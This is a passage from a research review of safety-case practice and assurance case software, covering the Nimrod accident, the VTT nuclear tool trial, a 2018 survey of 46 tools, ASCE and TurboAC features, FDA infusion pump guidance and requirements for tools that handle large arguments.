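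Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as success. A notation could make arguments quicker to write but harder to check, or more persuasive, which is an advantage only if the arguments are sound. Holloway asks whether it is worse for an argument to fail to convince people of a true claim or to convince them of a false one. For a safety reviewer, the second is presumably worse, so an experiment that only asked readers how clear they found a diagram would miss the more dangerous error.

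Holloway predicted that the safety community would eventually write and analyse its arguments mainly as text, with diagrams in a supporting role. He later developed a text format for this. *The Friendly Argument Notation (FAN)* defines the format through examples and allows counter-arguments. Holloway (2023) relaxed some of its rules, so authors no longer always have to state their reasoning explicitly.

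*Text vs graphs in argument analysis* describes an experiment outside engineering, in which 20 people analysed political debates using a text editor and a graph editor. Each editor had advantages and drawbacks, and neither was better overall. The participants took the arguments apart themselves, which is closer to writing a safety case than to reviewing a finished one.

Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic tested whether people's evaluations of arguments follow certain logical principles. They randomly divided 96 people into two groups and gave one group text and the other the text with a graph. One principle, anonymity, requires people to judge two sets of arguments alike if the connections within each set are the same, whatever the subject. People who saw the graph followed this principle more closely. This suggests that a diagram can draw attention to structure, which is useful for spotting unsupported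 claims. But a safety reviewer also has to judge the content, because two arguments with the same structure can rest on very different evidence.

Experiments with other engineering documents have favoured diagrams for some tasks and text for others. None of these experiments used a large safety case, so they don't show whether a reviewer would find more faults in a 500-node diagram or in the equivalent text. A diagram that helps with a dozen arguments on one page may lose its advantage when it covers 37 pages.

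In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins list practical reasons for the gap: a lack of public examples, companies' inability to share data, a shortage of funding, and the labour such research takes. A company is also unlikely to pay for the same safety work twice so that researchers can compare two methods. Habli and colleagues therefore recommend observing how engineers work with safety cases and using what they learn to choose the few experiments worth running.

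Anyone can download the CERN case as a document or as data, which removes one of these obstacles. Researchers could plant known faults in it, give some reviewers the diagram and others an outline, and compare how many faults each group found and how long it took.

### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case can also fail because it was poorly prepared, and a clearer layout may not fix that. In 2006 the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 was lost in an accident in Afghanistan. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the later review, concluded that preparing the aircraft's safety case with proper skill, care and attention would have prevented the loss. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, quotes him as saying that the case "was riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers".

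Hawkins, a safety researcher at the University of York, links this partly to size. He distinguishes a *risk argument*, which explains how the system's hazards arise and what controls them, from a *confidence argument*, which gives reasons to trust the risk argument. For an insulin pump, the risk argument would include the claim that the design deals with the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, while the confidence argument would include a claim that the analysts were competent.

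Most safety cases mix the two, and in Hawkins's view this typically produces large, often rambling arguments in which readers struggle to find the core reasoning about risk. Authors add to the problem by including possibly relevant material "just in case". He believes these habits led to the lack of focus on risk that Haddon-Cave criticised. On this account, even accurate extra pages can hide an error, because they take up the reviewer's attention.

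But Haddon-Cave, as Hawkins quotes him, mainly criticised the quality of the work. He called the Nimrod safety case essentially a paperwork exercise and wanted safety cases to be about managing risk instead of assuming safety. A shorter case would have made the missing dangers easier to notice, but someone would still have had to identify them.

Hawkins therefore argues that the existing notations are sufficient, that new tools are not needed, and that a better process would improve safety cases the most. In his method, a team pauses after adding each level of claims, looks for ways the argument might be wrong, and deals with them before continuing. He intends this to counter confirmation bias, the habit of collecting evidence for a conclusion already reached, and to stop teams from writing the case only after they have finished the design.

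The Nimrod findings support his emphasis on process, but they come from one very bad case. Hawkins demonstrates his own method on a simplified infusion pump, which is too small to show how the method would work with hundreds of nodes. He moves the confidence arguments and the arguments about how people will operate the system out of the main diagram, leaving markers that link to them. A reviewer can then read the risk argument without the rest, but has to follow the links to find out whether to trust it.

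## How have assurance case tools done in tests and surveys?

Hawkins thinks a better process matters more than new tools, while the practitioners Cheng and colleagues interviewed wanted better tools. Neither paper tests any tools, but two studies from around the time of those interviews evaluated some. Linnosmaa's *Structured safety case tools for nuclear facility automation* (2016), a master's thesis for the Finnish research centre VTT, describes trying out five. *Two Decades of Assurance Case Tools* (Maksimov, Fung and colleagues, 2018) graded 37 from published information. Most of the products have since changed or disappeared, so both studies are now mainly a record of what was available at the time.

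### A trial for the nuclear industry

VTT wanted to know whether power companies, their suppliers and independent assessors could use existing software to justify the safety of instrumentation and control systems, which monitor a nuclear plant and operate its equipment. In Finland, the owner of such a system has to satisfy the regulator, STUK.

Linnosmaa began by working out who would use a tool. An owner plans the case, developers fill in the argument and evidence, reviewers comment on it, and an administrator looks after the software. From their work he derived five categories of features:

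- *Planning*: assigning people and deadlines for gathering evidence
- *Structure*: building the argument, dividing it into modules and reusing templates
- *Data*: writing text, linking to documents and rating the evidence
- *Review*: commenting, automatic checks and exporting
- *Management*: user accounts, version history and security

His initial list had 12 tools. Several had vanished or would not install, and NASA's AdvoCATE was unfinished. He tested three commercial products (Astah GSN 1.1.0, ASCE 4.1.10 and NOR-STA 6.6) and two free plug-ins for the programming environment Eclipse (D-Case Editor and ACEdit). In his summary, he rated the plug-ins together:

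| Tool | Planning | Structure | Data | Review | Management |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astah GSN | none | strong | neutral | weak | none |
| ASCE | weak | neutral | strong | neutral | none |
| NOR-STA | none | neutral | strong | neutral | strong |
| Plug-ins | none | neutral | weak | weak | none |

These ratings are of little use for judging how the tools handle large cases, because only one item on his checklist, modules, directly concerns size, and it is one of several features that count towards "structure". His comments on the individual tools are more informative.

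### Two ways to display a large argument

ASCE displayed the argument as a diagram, in either GSN or CAE. Users could collapse and expand branches and filter the nodes to show only those of current interest. But this version had no modules. Authors could split a case into several diagrams and link nodes between them, but Linnosmaa found this a cumbersome way to handle the connections. He thought ASCE offered little help with a large diagram, even with the filters.

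ASCE handled evidence better. An author could write formatted text inside a node and link it to an excerpt from a Word or PDF file, so a reviewer of something like the CERN case would not have to search for the right passage. ASCE could also check a whole diagram for illegal connections, incomplete nodes and broken links. It detected changes in the evidence by comparing the size of each linked local file with its size at the last check, so it would presumably miss an edit that left the size unchanged.

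NOR-STA grew out of a series of research projects, and Argevide, a company spun off from Gdańsk University of Technology, has sold it since 2014, according to *Using Evidence-Based Arguments to Support Dependability Assurance*. It runs in a web browser and displays the argument as an indented list, like the outline of the battery argument given earlier, with small icons instead of GSN's shapes.

The list fitted more nodes on the screen than a diagram, and its branches were easier to open and close. But Linnosmaa found it harder to trace the links between nodes in the list, and harder to tell its icons apart than the diagram's shapes. NOR-STA's manual recommends the list for large arguments, but after using both layouts he could not say which was better. Both layouts were difficult to use for large systems.

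The 728-node example shows why a list can make links hard to follow. If every branch is open, the top claim is on line 1 and its strategy is on line 2. The three sub-claims that together support the top claim are on lines 3, 245 and 487, because everything beneath the first sub-claim comes before the second. Closing the branches brings the three together, but the reader can't see what supports them. A diagram puts the three side by side, but it runs out of width.

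NOR-STA was also the only one of the five tools that let an assessor rate each item of evidence and then calculated ratings for the claims above it. The calculation draws on Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical way of combining evidence that treats ignorance separately from disbelief. NOR-STA coloured the nodes from deep green for high confidence through yellow to red for great uncertainty, so a reader of a large case could start at the top and follow the red down to the weak evidence. The colours depend on the assessor's ratings, so if an assessor rates a poor test report too highly, the branch above it stays green.

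Several people could work on a NOR-STA case at the same time, with different permissions. They could see who had changed what and view the argument as it stood on an earlier date. But NOR-STA had no modules either, and Linnosmaa found no way to leave comments in it.

### Modules in the tools for small cases

Astah GSN, from the Japanese company Change Vision, did have modules. An author could divide a large argument into smaller diagrams and reuse an old argument as a template for a new one. It supported the GSN standard better than the other four tools.

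Although Astah was the commercial tool best equipped to divide up a large case, Linnosmaa recommended it only for compact arguments about simple systems. It lacked most of what a team would need to write and review a large case. It was a single-user tool with no version history. Reviewers could attach notes to a diagram, but could not hold a discussion or track changes as they would in a word processor. Links to evidence could not point to a particular passage, and the tool had no built-in way to rate evidence, so he tried colours and small icons instead.

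The two plug-ins also supported modules but had few other features. ACEdit began as a postgraduate project at the University of York, and its developers no longer supported it. It let an author draw a GSN diagram and type a description of each node, with no formatting or links to documents. Its checking functions either did not work or came with instructions too unclear to follow.

D-Case Editor, which came from the Japanese dependable-systems research project DEOS, was designed to do more. Its manual describes a library of argument patterns, consistency checks, and a way to connect a safety case to a running system for monitoring. Linnosmaa found it promising but could not use it fully, partly because most of the documentation was in Japanese. He never worked out what some of the node properties meant.

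### How much weight the trial can bear

Linnosmaa concluded that none of the five tools was ready for large-scale industrial use in the nuclear field, and he recommended none of them in its current form. NOR-STA came closest, followed by ASCE, which he recommended over the others for anyone who had to use GSN or CAE. Four of the five supported only one user at a time, and none could produce the specific safety reports that a nuclear project needs. He thought the tools were best suited to a component or subsystem, and expected that engineers would eventually assemble larger cases from modules written by different teams and suppliers.

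Linnosmaa's test is better evidence about ASCE than the brief criticism by Cheng and colleagues two years later, because he names a version and describes what it could and could not do. He did not test TurboAC, so his results neither support nor weaken their criticism of it.

But one person did the trial in limited time, and it mostly records whether a feature was present. His account mentions no timed tasks and doesn't give the size of any sample case, so his remarks on large cases are an informed user's judgement, not a measurement. He may also have missed some features, since he concluded that only Astah let an author reuse saved arguments, although D-Case Editor's manual lists a pattern library. He acknowledged that he had taken many of his requirements on a "best guess" basis, and that learning each tool in a short time was one of the biggest challenges.

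### A survey of 46 tools

Maksimov and colleagues covered far more products by reading about them. They first searched six conferences and journals by hand and picked out ten relevant papers from 2015 to 2017. They used these to design a search of four digital libraries, which returned 952 papers, including eight of the ten. After removing duplicates and irrelevant papers, they had 82. They also read through the first 100 results of a Google search and consulted experts.

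The searches found 46 tools. Eight, including TurboAC, came only from the Google search, so a reader of the academic literature could easily have missed TurboAC. Nine of the 46 had too little information available to judge. The researchers graded the other 37 on six functions, and 32 of those 37 supported GSN. The grades were A (strong support), B (moderate), C (minimal) and D (no support).

| Function | Support among the 37 tools |
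|---|---|
| Creating a case | 43% minimal, 49% moderate |
| Maintaining it | 51% minimal, 41% moderate |
| Assessing it | 19% none, 38% moderate, 19% strong |
| Collaboration | 68% none |
| Reporting | 57% none |
| Integration with other safety work | 38% none, 40% moderate, 0% strong |

The figures are slightly generous, because the researchers gave some tools a split grade and counted the higher half.

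Two tools, Resolute and ENTRUST, received the top grade for creating a case. Resolute generates the argument from a model of the system's architecture. ENTRUST is for software that adapts itself while running. It repeats its checks while the system runs and updates the safety case to match, which also earned it a top grade for maintenance. A third tool, ETB, records when each analysis was last run and repeats any that are out of date.

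Maksimov and colleagues point out that tools that build the argument from a model work only for systems that engineers have modelled in the right language. They knew of no tool that could generate complete cases across a broad range of fields. Automatic generation also doesn't limit the size of a case. AutoCert's proof about the aircraft autopilot was unreadable until people reorganised it, so a tool could earn the top grade for creating cases and still leave reviewers with more to read.

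The results for collaboration match those of the VTT trial. About 25 of the 37 tools did not support teamwork, and about 21 could not produce reports. The tools that had these features were mostly industrial products. Many of the others came from research groups, which may have little reason to add such features to a prototype. The thesis *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* found a similar mix among tools for security cases. Researchers had created seven of the 16 tools that appeared in published work.

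#### What documents can't show

The researchers took their grades from papers, manuals and websites and did not try the tools. They warn that a tool may have received a low grade because nobody had described a feature properly. A tool could also have received too high a grade, since a paper can describe software that no longer runs. In 2016, Linnosmaa found that NASA's CertWare seemed unsupported and unavailable, and he could not install the British tool ISCaDE. Two years later, Maksimov and colleagues included both among their 37 tools and named ISCaDE as an industrial product that supports collaboration or reporting.

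They also named ASCE. In the VTT trial, ASCE could export a case to Word or as a web page, but it offered a team little beyond passwords and file locking. The two accounts are compatible if the survey grades were for reporting. The grades alone don't show whether they were, and someone choosing a tool for a team of ten would want to know.

The survey's main limitation for large safety cases is its choice of functions. None of the six covers how easily a reader can find a node, follow a path or see which parts depend on one another, or how many nodes a tool can handle. A tool that displayed 500 nodes illegibly could still score well if it generated the argument automatically and kept the evidence up to date. The survey therefore supports the complaint that tools were weak in 2018, but it can't confirm that they handled large cases badly.

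### What has happened to the tools since

The club behind the GSN working group keeps a list of software that supports the notation. The Safety Critical Systems Club's *Tools* page, last updated in May 2025, shows how the five products from the VTT trial have fared:

| Tool | Version tested for VTT | Later status |
|---|---|---|
| ASCE | 4.1.10, no modules | Version 5.1 came out in 2022; modules need a plug-in that costs extra |
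| NOR-STA | 6.6, no modules | Version 7.9 came out in 2022; partial support for modules |
| Astah GSN | 1.1.0, with modules | Being withdrawn as a separate product; GSN continues in Astah System Safety |
| D-Case Editor | Free plug-in, with modules | Still listed, but apparently dormant |
| ACEdit | Free plug-in, already unsupported | Not listed |

According to the Safety Critical Systems Club, D-Case Editor was apparently last updated in 2011, but Linnosmaa recorded an update in the summer of 2015. Either way, the tool has not been updated for a decade.

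The biggest change for large cases is that the two strongest tools in the trial now offer some form of modules. Linnosmaa had counted the lack of modules as a weakness of both. NOR-STA's makers are still working on their modules, and have also added argument templates and connections to outside stores of evidence, such as SharePoint.

Astah's argument editor is now part of a broader product for designing and analysing safety-critical systems. An engineer can turn a component in a design diagram into an evidence node, or a requirement into a goal, and the software automatically links the new node to its source. Astah now advertises team features, including merging files and comparing diagrams, although it lists these under system modelling, not GSN. Astah can also import GSN diagrams from ASCE using a script. An AI assistant creates and explains design diagrams, and users can connect an outside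 AI agent to read and change their models.

AdvoCATE, which was unfinished in 2016, has reached version 2.0 and supports modules and patterns, but anyone who wants it has to ask NASA whether it is available. The Safety Critical Systems Club also lists three tools that appear in neither the trial nor the survey's discussion, including Socrates, which the CERN authors used, and gsn2x, a small free program that turns a text file into a GSN diagram and treats several files as modules.

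The third, safeTbox, works inside Enterprise Architect, a widely used program for modelling systems. It supports modules and links an argument directly to the fault trees and risk assessments stored there. Its developers still regard large cases as an unsolved problem. Fraunhofer IESE's *GSN with safeTbox* says their research aims include helping several teams work on one consistent safety case and giving each kind of reader a suitable view of the argument.

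Research on modules also continues in Gdańsk, where NOR-STA began. *Automated Generation of Modular Assurance Cases with the System Assurance Reference Model* (Wardziński and Jarzębowicz, 2024) describes a prototype that generates a modular case for a system made of components. The case contains an argument that each component meets the obligations the designers assigned to it.

The club's list has eight tools and the survey has 46, but the difference doesn't show how many have been discontinued. The list covers only tools that support GSN, and the club says it is incomplete. GessNet's TurboAC, for instance, is missing from the list but may still be on sale.

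Most of the list's descriptions come from vendors' websites and marketing, so it is not an evaluation either. The club says it endorses none of the products. *Assurance Case Tools* (2021), a page from the US standards agency NIST, is even less help to a buyer, since it names only ASCE and carries a similar disclaimer.

No general comparison of assurance case tools appears to have come out since 2020. Maksimov, Kokaly and Chechik (2020) re-examined ten of the tools from their earlier survey, but only for features that help assess an argument. Later papers mostly introduce a new tool and rely on the older surveys to cover the others. *Trusta* (2023), for example, calls existing tools "still immature" and says that most of the techniques they support for creating and evaluating cases still depend heavily on manual work. *SmartGSN* (2024) presents an online tool that uses language models, and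 tests how well the tool detects patterns in an argument.

Nobody has publicly repeated the VTT trial with current versions of the tools, so it is unknown whether the new modules in ASCE and NOR-STA would change its conclusion. An engineer could find out by loading the CERN case into each tool and timing a few ordinary tasks, such as tracing one claim to its evidence or finding every claim that depends on a given component.

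## What do ASCE and TurboAC offer for large cases?

Cheng and colleagues named ASCE and TurboAC together when they criticised the tools available in 2018, but the products have little in common. ASCE is a general editor for safety cases in any industry, and Adelard has published a fair amount about how it works. GessNet made TurboAC mainly for medical devices, and there is very little public information about it.

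### Finding a node in ASCE

ASCE consists of an editor and two kinds of extension. A *schema* defines the types of node and link in a notation, and Denney and Pai mention schemas for GSN, CAE and fault trees. A *plug-in* adds a function, such as a new kind of report. Users can write both themselves, according to Adelard's *ASCE 5 Extensibility API is now available!* A company with an unusual need could therefore build its own feature if it has a programmer available. Netkachova and Bloomfield (2015) did something like this when they built a tool on ASCE that partly automates writing claims from standard CAE fragments.

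A reader who opens a 500-node case can collapse branches and filter nodes, as Linnosmaa did in 2016. Adelard's *ASCE* flyer also advertises colour coding to pick out the parts of the argument that need more work. The datasheet for version 5.1 lists three more aids to navigation: a bird's eye view, a table view and user views. It does not explain the bird's eye view, which is presumably a small overview of the whole diagram.

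The table could be the quickest way to find something. In version 5, Adelard let users sort, group and search it, hide columns, and export the result. If the CERN case were in ASCE, a reviewer could go through its 70 items of evidence in the table without scrolling past the other 436 nodes. But the table separates the evidence from the reasoning above it, so the reviewer would still need the diagram to judge whether each item supports its claim.

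A user view is a part of the case selected by hand. Denney and Pai explain that people can open, edit and save these views separately, and that ASCE keeps them consistent with the original diagram. An author could make one for the engineers responsible for CERN's beam monitors, containing the beam monitor branch and the claims elsewhere that rely on it. The author has to know which claims those are, and presumably has to add any new ones later. NASA's AdvoCATE can select the nodes with a query instead.

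### Keeping the case in step with its evidence

Each ASCE node can hold its own text and links, so a 500-node case can contain 500 short documents, any of which may go out of date.

ASCE addresses this mainly with the *Dynamic Narrative Region* (DNR), a passage in a node's text that comes from an outside source, such as a set of test results. *Application of a Commercial Assurance Case Tool to Support Software Certification Services* (Emmet and Guerra, 2005), written by two Adelard employees, describes how it works. When an author imports the passage, ASCE calculates a checksum, a number that almost any edit to the content would change. Before publishing the case, the author can have ASCE check every DNR against its source. An earlier approval can stand if nothing has changed; otherwise, a reviewer needs to decide whether the claims still hold.

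The checksum is stricter than the size check that Linnosmaa saw on ordinary linked files. If somebody edits a plain text report to change a test result from "passed" to "failed", the file stays the same size, but its checksum would almost certainly change. Emmet and Guerra suggest using DNRs for critical evidence.

After a change is found, someone has to work out what it affects. Emmet and Guerra write that an algorithm could identify every claim that relies on an item of evidence, but they don't make clear whether ASCE already included one or users would have to develop it. In the 728-node example, the list would contain six claims, one at each level. The list would be longer in the CERN case, where 70 evidence nodes draw on 12 documents, an average of about six nodes per document.

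Such an algorithm follows the links that authors have drawn, so it can't find a dependency that nobody has recorded. In the CERN case, it would have missed all six dependencies between branches until the authors added the cross-references.

The *difference tool* may save the most time for reviewers who have seen a case before. It compares two versions of an ASCE file and reports changes to structure and text. If 20 of 500 nodes have changed since last year, the reviewer can start with those 20. The unchanged nodes still need review, because a new assumption near the top of the argument can undermine hundreds of them.

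These features partly address Cheng and colleagues' complaint about managing change, since ASCE could detect changed evidence long before 2018. But the participants were mainly worried about changes to requirements. Adelard sells a connection to IBM's requirements database, DOORS, that lets an ASCE case refer to evidence stored there. Someone still has to judge how a changed requirement affects the argument.

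### Comments, progress and reports

Emmet and Guerra say that an auditor can mark nodes in ASCE as audited, completed or accepted. Anyone looking at the top of the diagram can then see how far the review has got. When a review takes several weeks, this also saves the auditor from keeping a separate list.

ASCE 5.1 added comments that appear as nodes on the diagram. A reviewer links a comment to the node it concerns, the author responds, and someone marks the comment as addressed. Comments add to the crowding on a diagram, so users can hide all of them or only the addressed ones, across the whole case or in one branch. Adelard's *ASCE 5.1 delivers enhanced functionality, support for GSN v3* describes the same controls for defeaters.

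Hiding defeaters could noticeably shrink the displayed CERN case, since 105 of its 506 nodes are defeaters. However, some defeaters have further argument beneath them, and Adelard doesn't explain what happens to those lower nodes when the defeaters are hidden. A reviewer would also want to see the defeaters at some point.

Both features belong to Adelard's new schema for CAE. Authors who use GSN can mark a node or link as challenged or defeated, following version 3 of the GSN standard, but they do not get the new comment nodes. A separate plug-in for "embedded issues" works with any notation and lets authors record defeaters inside a node's text.

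Reviewers can read a case in a read-only version of ASCE, and authors can export it to Word, PDF or a set of linked web pages. Adelard's *ASCE Software Overview* says these reports will speed up approval, but gives no figures. An assessor who receives only the Word file has to read a long document without the filters, collapsible branches or table. The read-only version should be better for a large case, though a reviewer presumably can't add comments in it.

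A company can now also buy a floating licence, which lets a pool of people share a limited number of seats. This makes it cheaper to give occasional reviewers access, but sharing seats is different from editing one case together, as the CERN team did in Socrates.

### Does ASCE have modules?

Published accounts of ASCE appear to disagree about modules. Linnosmaa found no modules in version 4.1.10, but Denney and Pai include modular GSN among the notations that ASCE's schemas can recognise. The datasheet for version 5.1 lists modular GSN as a "cost option".

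The most likely explanation is that modules have always been sold separately, so someone testing the standard product would not have found them. In 2005, Emmet and Guerra listed modular cases as future work. By 2022, Adelard was describing its modular GSN as "updated" for the latest standard, so an earlier version must have existed. Adelard's material does not date that version, so another possibility is that it came out after Linnosmaa's trial.

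Adelard's *Modular GSN Extension* describes what the extra money buys. Each module is a separate ASCE file, and an *architecture view* shows all the modules on one diagram. Early in a project, users can sketch the planned modules and the dependencies between them. After writing the modules, they can run a scan to find the actual links and compare these with the plan. Adelard's *Goal structuring notation* adds that the software can update the architecture view automatically.

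The comparison could be valuable in a case written by several teams. If the plan shows the braking and power supply modules as independent but the scan finds a link between them, someone should ask why. Like the search for affected claims, the scan can only find links that the authors have made.

The add-on is for GSN, while the new comments and the controls for hiding defeaters are for CAE. As Adelard describes them, ASCE's features for managing large cases are therefore not all available in one notation.

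### Was the 2018 criticism of ASCE fair?

Adelard sells ASCE to the defence, nuclear, rail and medical industries, among others, so only one of Cheng and colleagues' two criticisms can apply to it, the lack of features for "effectively handling scalability". Denney and Pai, who develop a rival tool, call ASCE mature and possibly among the most widely used tools.

The criticism was too harsh about ASCE's features, because ASCE already had collapsible branches, filters and a way to compare versions. But the criticism included the word "effectively", and Linnosmaa's trial supports the milder claim that ASCE's features for large cases did not help enough.

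Versions 5 and 5.1 came out after the 2018 paper and address part of the problem. How well they do so is hard to judge, because most of the evidence comes from Adelard:

| Feature | Evidence from outside Adelard |
|---|---|
| Collapsing and filtering branches | Linnosmaa tried both in 2016 |
| Hand-picked views | Independent description, no test |
| DNRs and the difference tool | Independent description, no test |
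| Modules | Independent mention, no test |
| Sorting, grouping and searching in the version 5 table | None |
| Hiding comments and defeaters | None |
| Better performance with large cases | None |

The last row is the only improvement that Adelard explicitly links to large cases in its announcement of version 5.1. Adelard does not say how large a case it tried or how much faster the software became. A diagram that opens faster is more pleasant to use, but it is no easier to understand.

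Adelard released ASCE 5.1 in October 2022, and it appears to be the current version. In mid-2026, the index of Adelard's website included newer announcements but no newer release. The company offers a free evaluation copy with all the functions, so an independent researcher could test these features on a large case.

### What TurboAC does

The fullest outside description of TurboAC appears to be three sentences in Denney and Pai's review of other tools. An author builds the argument from three GSN elements (goals, strategies and solutions) and can also display it as a table. TurboAC also lets the author draw fault trees, fill in failure modes and effects analyses, and create risk traceability matrices. Internal links connect these analyses to the argument.

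A *risk traceability matrix* is a table that matches each hazard with the measures that control it and the tests of those measures. One hazard in the FDA's infusion pump guidance is uncontrolled flow, in which fluid runs into the patient without the pump regulating it. Its possible causes include a broken valve and a pump placed much higher than the patient. A manufacturer could enter the valve in the failure table, draw a fault tree showing how its failure leads to uncontrolled flow, and use the matrix to match the hazard with a protective mechanism and its test. A solution node could then refer to this analysis in the same program.

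That would ease two difficulties of reviewing large cases. Reviewers would spend less time searching other documents for evidence, and a hazard with no control would show up as a gap in the matrix, provided the manufacturer had identified the hazard.

According to Denney and Pai's description, TurboAC's small set of symbols has no equivalent for the context, justification and assumption in the battery diagram, so only six of the diagram's nine nodes would remain. The diagram's author could put the assumption about the spare battery in the text of another node, where a reviewer might overlook it, or turn it into a goal that needs its own evidence.

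Denney and Pai mention no modules, views or collapsible branches in TurboAC. They may simply have left them out, given how little they wrote.

### How infusion pumps created a market

TurboAC closely matches what the FDA began asking infusion pump makers for, though GessNet's reasons for developing it are not on record. The FDA's scheme of claims, arguments and evidence corresponds roughly to TurboAC's three elements. In its guidance, the FDA also lists fault trees and failure modes and effects analysis as suitable techniques, and says a traceability analysis is useful for showing that every hazardous situation has a control.

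The FDA had found that infusion pumps suffered from software errors, broken components, battery failures and confusing controls, and that better design could have prevented many of the resulting injuries. It issued a draft of the guidance in April 2010. In August, Medtech Insight's *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says* (2010) reported the FDA's view that manufacturers' first attempts at assurance cases had not been very successful.

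The final version followed in December 2014 and covers modified pumps as well as new ones (Federal Register, 2014). A company that had sold a pump for years without a safety case would therefore be expected to write one when it next made a significant change.

Manufacturers expected this to take much more work than the FDA did. The FDA's *Safety Assurance Case* (2014), a document justifying the new paperwork, estimated 112 hours per case. One commenter had informally surveyed manufacturers, who gave an average of 12.83 months of one person's time. At 160 hours a month, that is about 2,050 hours, or 18 times the FDA's figure. Another commenter estimated 560 hours for an experienced team, allowing ten hours for each of the 56 hazards in the draft.

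The FDA kept its own estimate, objecting that the survey did not explain its method and that much of the work, such as identifying hazards and gathering test data, was already compulsory. For comparison, the CERN case took about 735 hours, counting eight hours to a working day. Whichever figure is closest, a program that combined the hazard analysis with the argument would have appealed to these companies.

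Pump cases can also be large. If each of the 56 hazards had one claim, one strategy and two controls, with each control represented by a claim and an item of evidence, the hazards alone would need 336 nodes. A tool for this market had to handle large cases, even if its buyers all made similar products.

### Why the market was narrow

The FDA's document gives two figures for the number of companies affected, 31 respondents a year in a table and 46 registered manufacturers in the text. Even 46 companies is a small market for specialised software, and since the guidance is not binding, not all of them needed to buy it.

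Companies that did write a safety case had alternatives to TurboAC. AAMI, a US standards body for medical equipment, published a 51-page guide for pump makers, *Medical device safety assurance case guidance* (2019). Its contents list on the retailer Standards.ie's site includes a template for an infusion pump case and an annex on choosing a tool. ASCE was also available, and Adelard's *Medical devices* page mentions experience with several infusion pumps.

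The potential market has since grown. The FDA still lists its infusion pump guidance as final, and ISO's *Health software and health IT systems safety, effectiveness and security* (2025) gives guidance on assurance cases for medical devices and health software in general. TurboAC's mix of failure tables, fault trees and traceability would suit many of these products, if GessNet has kept it up to date.

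It is unclear whether it has. There is little evidence about TurboAC from after 2018, and there seems to be no published trial or user account. A prospective buyer would have to ask GessNet whether it still sells the product and what the current version can do.

The part of the 2018 criticism about a narrow field therefore fits TurboAC well. "Limited adoption" is also plausible for a product aimed at a few dozen companies, although Cheng and colleagues give no customer numbers. Nobody has published enough to show whether TurboAC handled large cases badly.

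## What would a tool for large safety cases have to do?

ASCE and TurboAC are hard to judge partly because there seems to be no agreed list of what a tool for large safety cases should do. Even Linnosmaa's checklist for VTT had only one item about size. Practitioners have described their problems and made a few requests, and researchers have inferred other requirements from those problems or from their own projects.

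### What practitioners reported

The people Cheng and colleagues interviewed made the most direct requests. They wanted help with size and with change impact analysis, and they wanted diagrams combined with text and tables.

Almendra (2023), in *On the Integration of Requirements Engineering and Assurance Case Development*, surveyed 31 people about how safety cases fit in with work on requirements (the statements of what a system must do). Twenty-four of them had worked on safety-critical systems for more than ten years. Thirteen of the 31 said people very often or always consulted the safety case when analysing a request to change the system, while 19 thought the two jobs should be combined. For writing specifications, the numbers were 12 and 25. One respondent, who had investigated fatal accidents, said poorly understood changes were a major factor in about half of them.

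To see what a change affects, engineers need up-to-date links between requirements, hazards and tests. Twelve respondents usually kept these items and their links in a single tool. But four recorded the links only in certification documents, and three created them only after development, too late to help anyone assess a design change. There was also little sign of automation. Only eight people answered the question about it, of whom two said they had none and four mentioned reporting features.

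Twenty-four respondents usually wrote several arguments about a system, in one report or several, and most did not work with a single enormous argument. A tool therefore has to show how separate arguments fit together as well as display a big diagram.

Almendra recruited respondents through personal contacts, direct invitations and online groups. Another 41 people started the survey but did not finish it. Those who finished were probably unusually interested in the subject, so the survey is better evidence of what happens in some companies than of how common it is.

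### AdvoCATE's requirements

Denney and Pai, who developed AdvoCATE (the Assurance Case Automation Toolset) at NASA's Ames Research Center, give the most detailed list of requirements. In NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases*, Denney says they had written safety cases themselves and found it a lot of work.

From this experience, and from feedback from other NASA users and projects, they identified four needs. Authors have to keep the case consistent with a changing system and give large arguments a manageable structure. Different readers have to be able to understand the case, and developers and assessors need help to analyse and review it. Denney and Pai turned these needs into four requirements for AdvoCATE:

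- *R1, creation.* Authors can define argument patterns, and the tool fills them in automatically. It can also include evidence and reasoning from formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for checking software.
- *R2, complexity.* Authors can organise an argument into modules and into a hierarchy.
- *R3, comprehension.* Readers can query the argument and see the results as views suited to their roles.
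- *R4, evaluation.* Users can calculate metrics, check properties of the argument's structure and generate reports.

A view under R3 might show a manager how the design deals with the most serious hazards, or show an author which claims still lack support. Under R4, a user might check that every claim leads to evidence, or that a particular type of claim has at least two independent lines of support.

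Denney and Pai hypothesize that automation will save time and prevent badly formed arguments. Denney told NASA that people who evaluate safety cases are key users of a tool like AdvoCATE, but that he and Pai had no personal experience of evaluating them. R4 is therefore less well founded than R1, which is about work they had done themselves.

Norbert Carte, who works for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission but writes in a personal capacity, lists three common maintenance problems. Authors repeat information about concerns that affect many parts of a system, arguments gradually stop matching the design, and somebody has to rework the reviewers' views by hand. He proposes storing hazards, requirements, tests and evidence once, in a network of linked items.

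### Safety information in ordinary project tools

Software teams already record requirements and tasks in issue trackers such as Jira. Almendra proposes putting safety information there too, so that each hazard becomes an entry with links to the requirements and tests that deal with it. This is Almendra's own design goal, since the survey had a question about whether to combine safety work with software development, but none about where people wanted to keep the information.

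Almendra's prototype, ARCADE, copies the entries and links from the issue tracker and checks them for contradictions. If it finds any, it explains them and stops. Otherwise it infers further links, sorts the information and generates fragments of a safety argument in GSN. A team can run ARCADE at any time, so they don't have to maintain a separate diagram throughout the project.

Each company first has to write software to extract its own data, and may have to extend ARCADE's definitions to match its regulations. Almendra tried the prototype on public data about an infusion pump and a drone system, where it revealed missing links, and asked practitioners for their opinions. Almendra concludes that ARCADE has the potential to help teams work together, which is a fair conclusion from two demonstrations and a set of opinions.

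Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2023), in *Leveraging Traceability to Integrate Safety Analysis Artifacts into the Software Development Process*, also connect safety cases to Jira, but they want developers to record the reason for each change. Safety experts in their group's earlier research had said these reasons were important.

### The combined list

| Requirement | Who asked for it | A possible test |
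|---|---|---|
| Help readers navigate hundreds of nodes | Practitioners, in Cheng and colleagues | Time readers as they trace claims to their evidence in the CERN case |
| Show what a change may affect | Practitioners, in Cheng and colleagues; researchers Denney and Pai | Make changes with known effects, then count missed effects and false alarms |
| Combine diagrams with text and tables | Practitioners, in Cheng and colleagues | Edit a claim once and check that all three agree |
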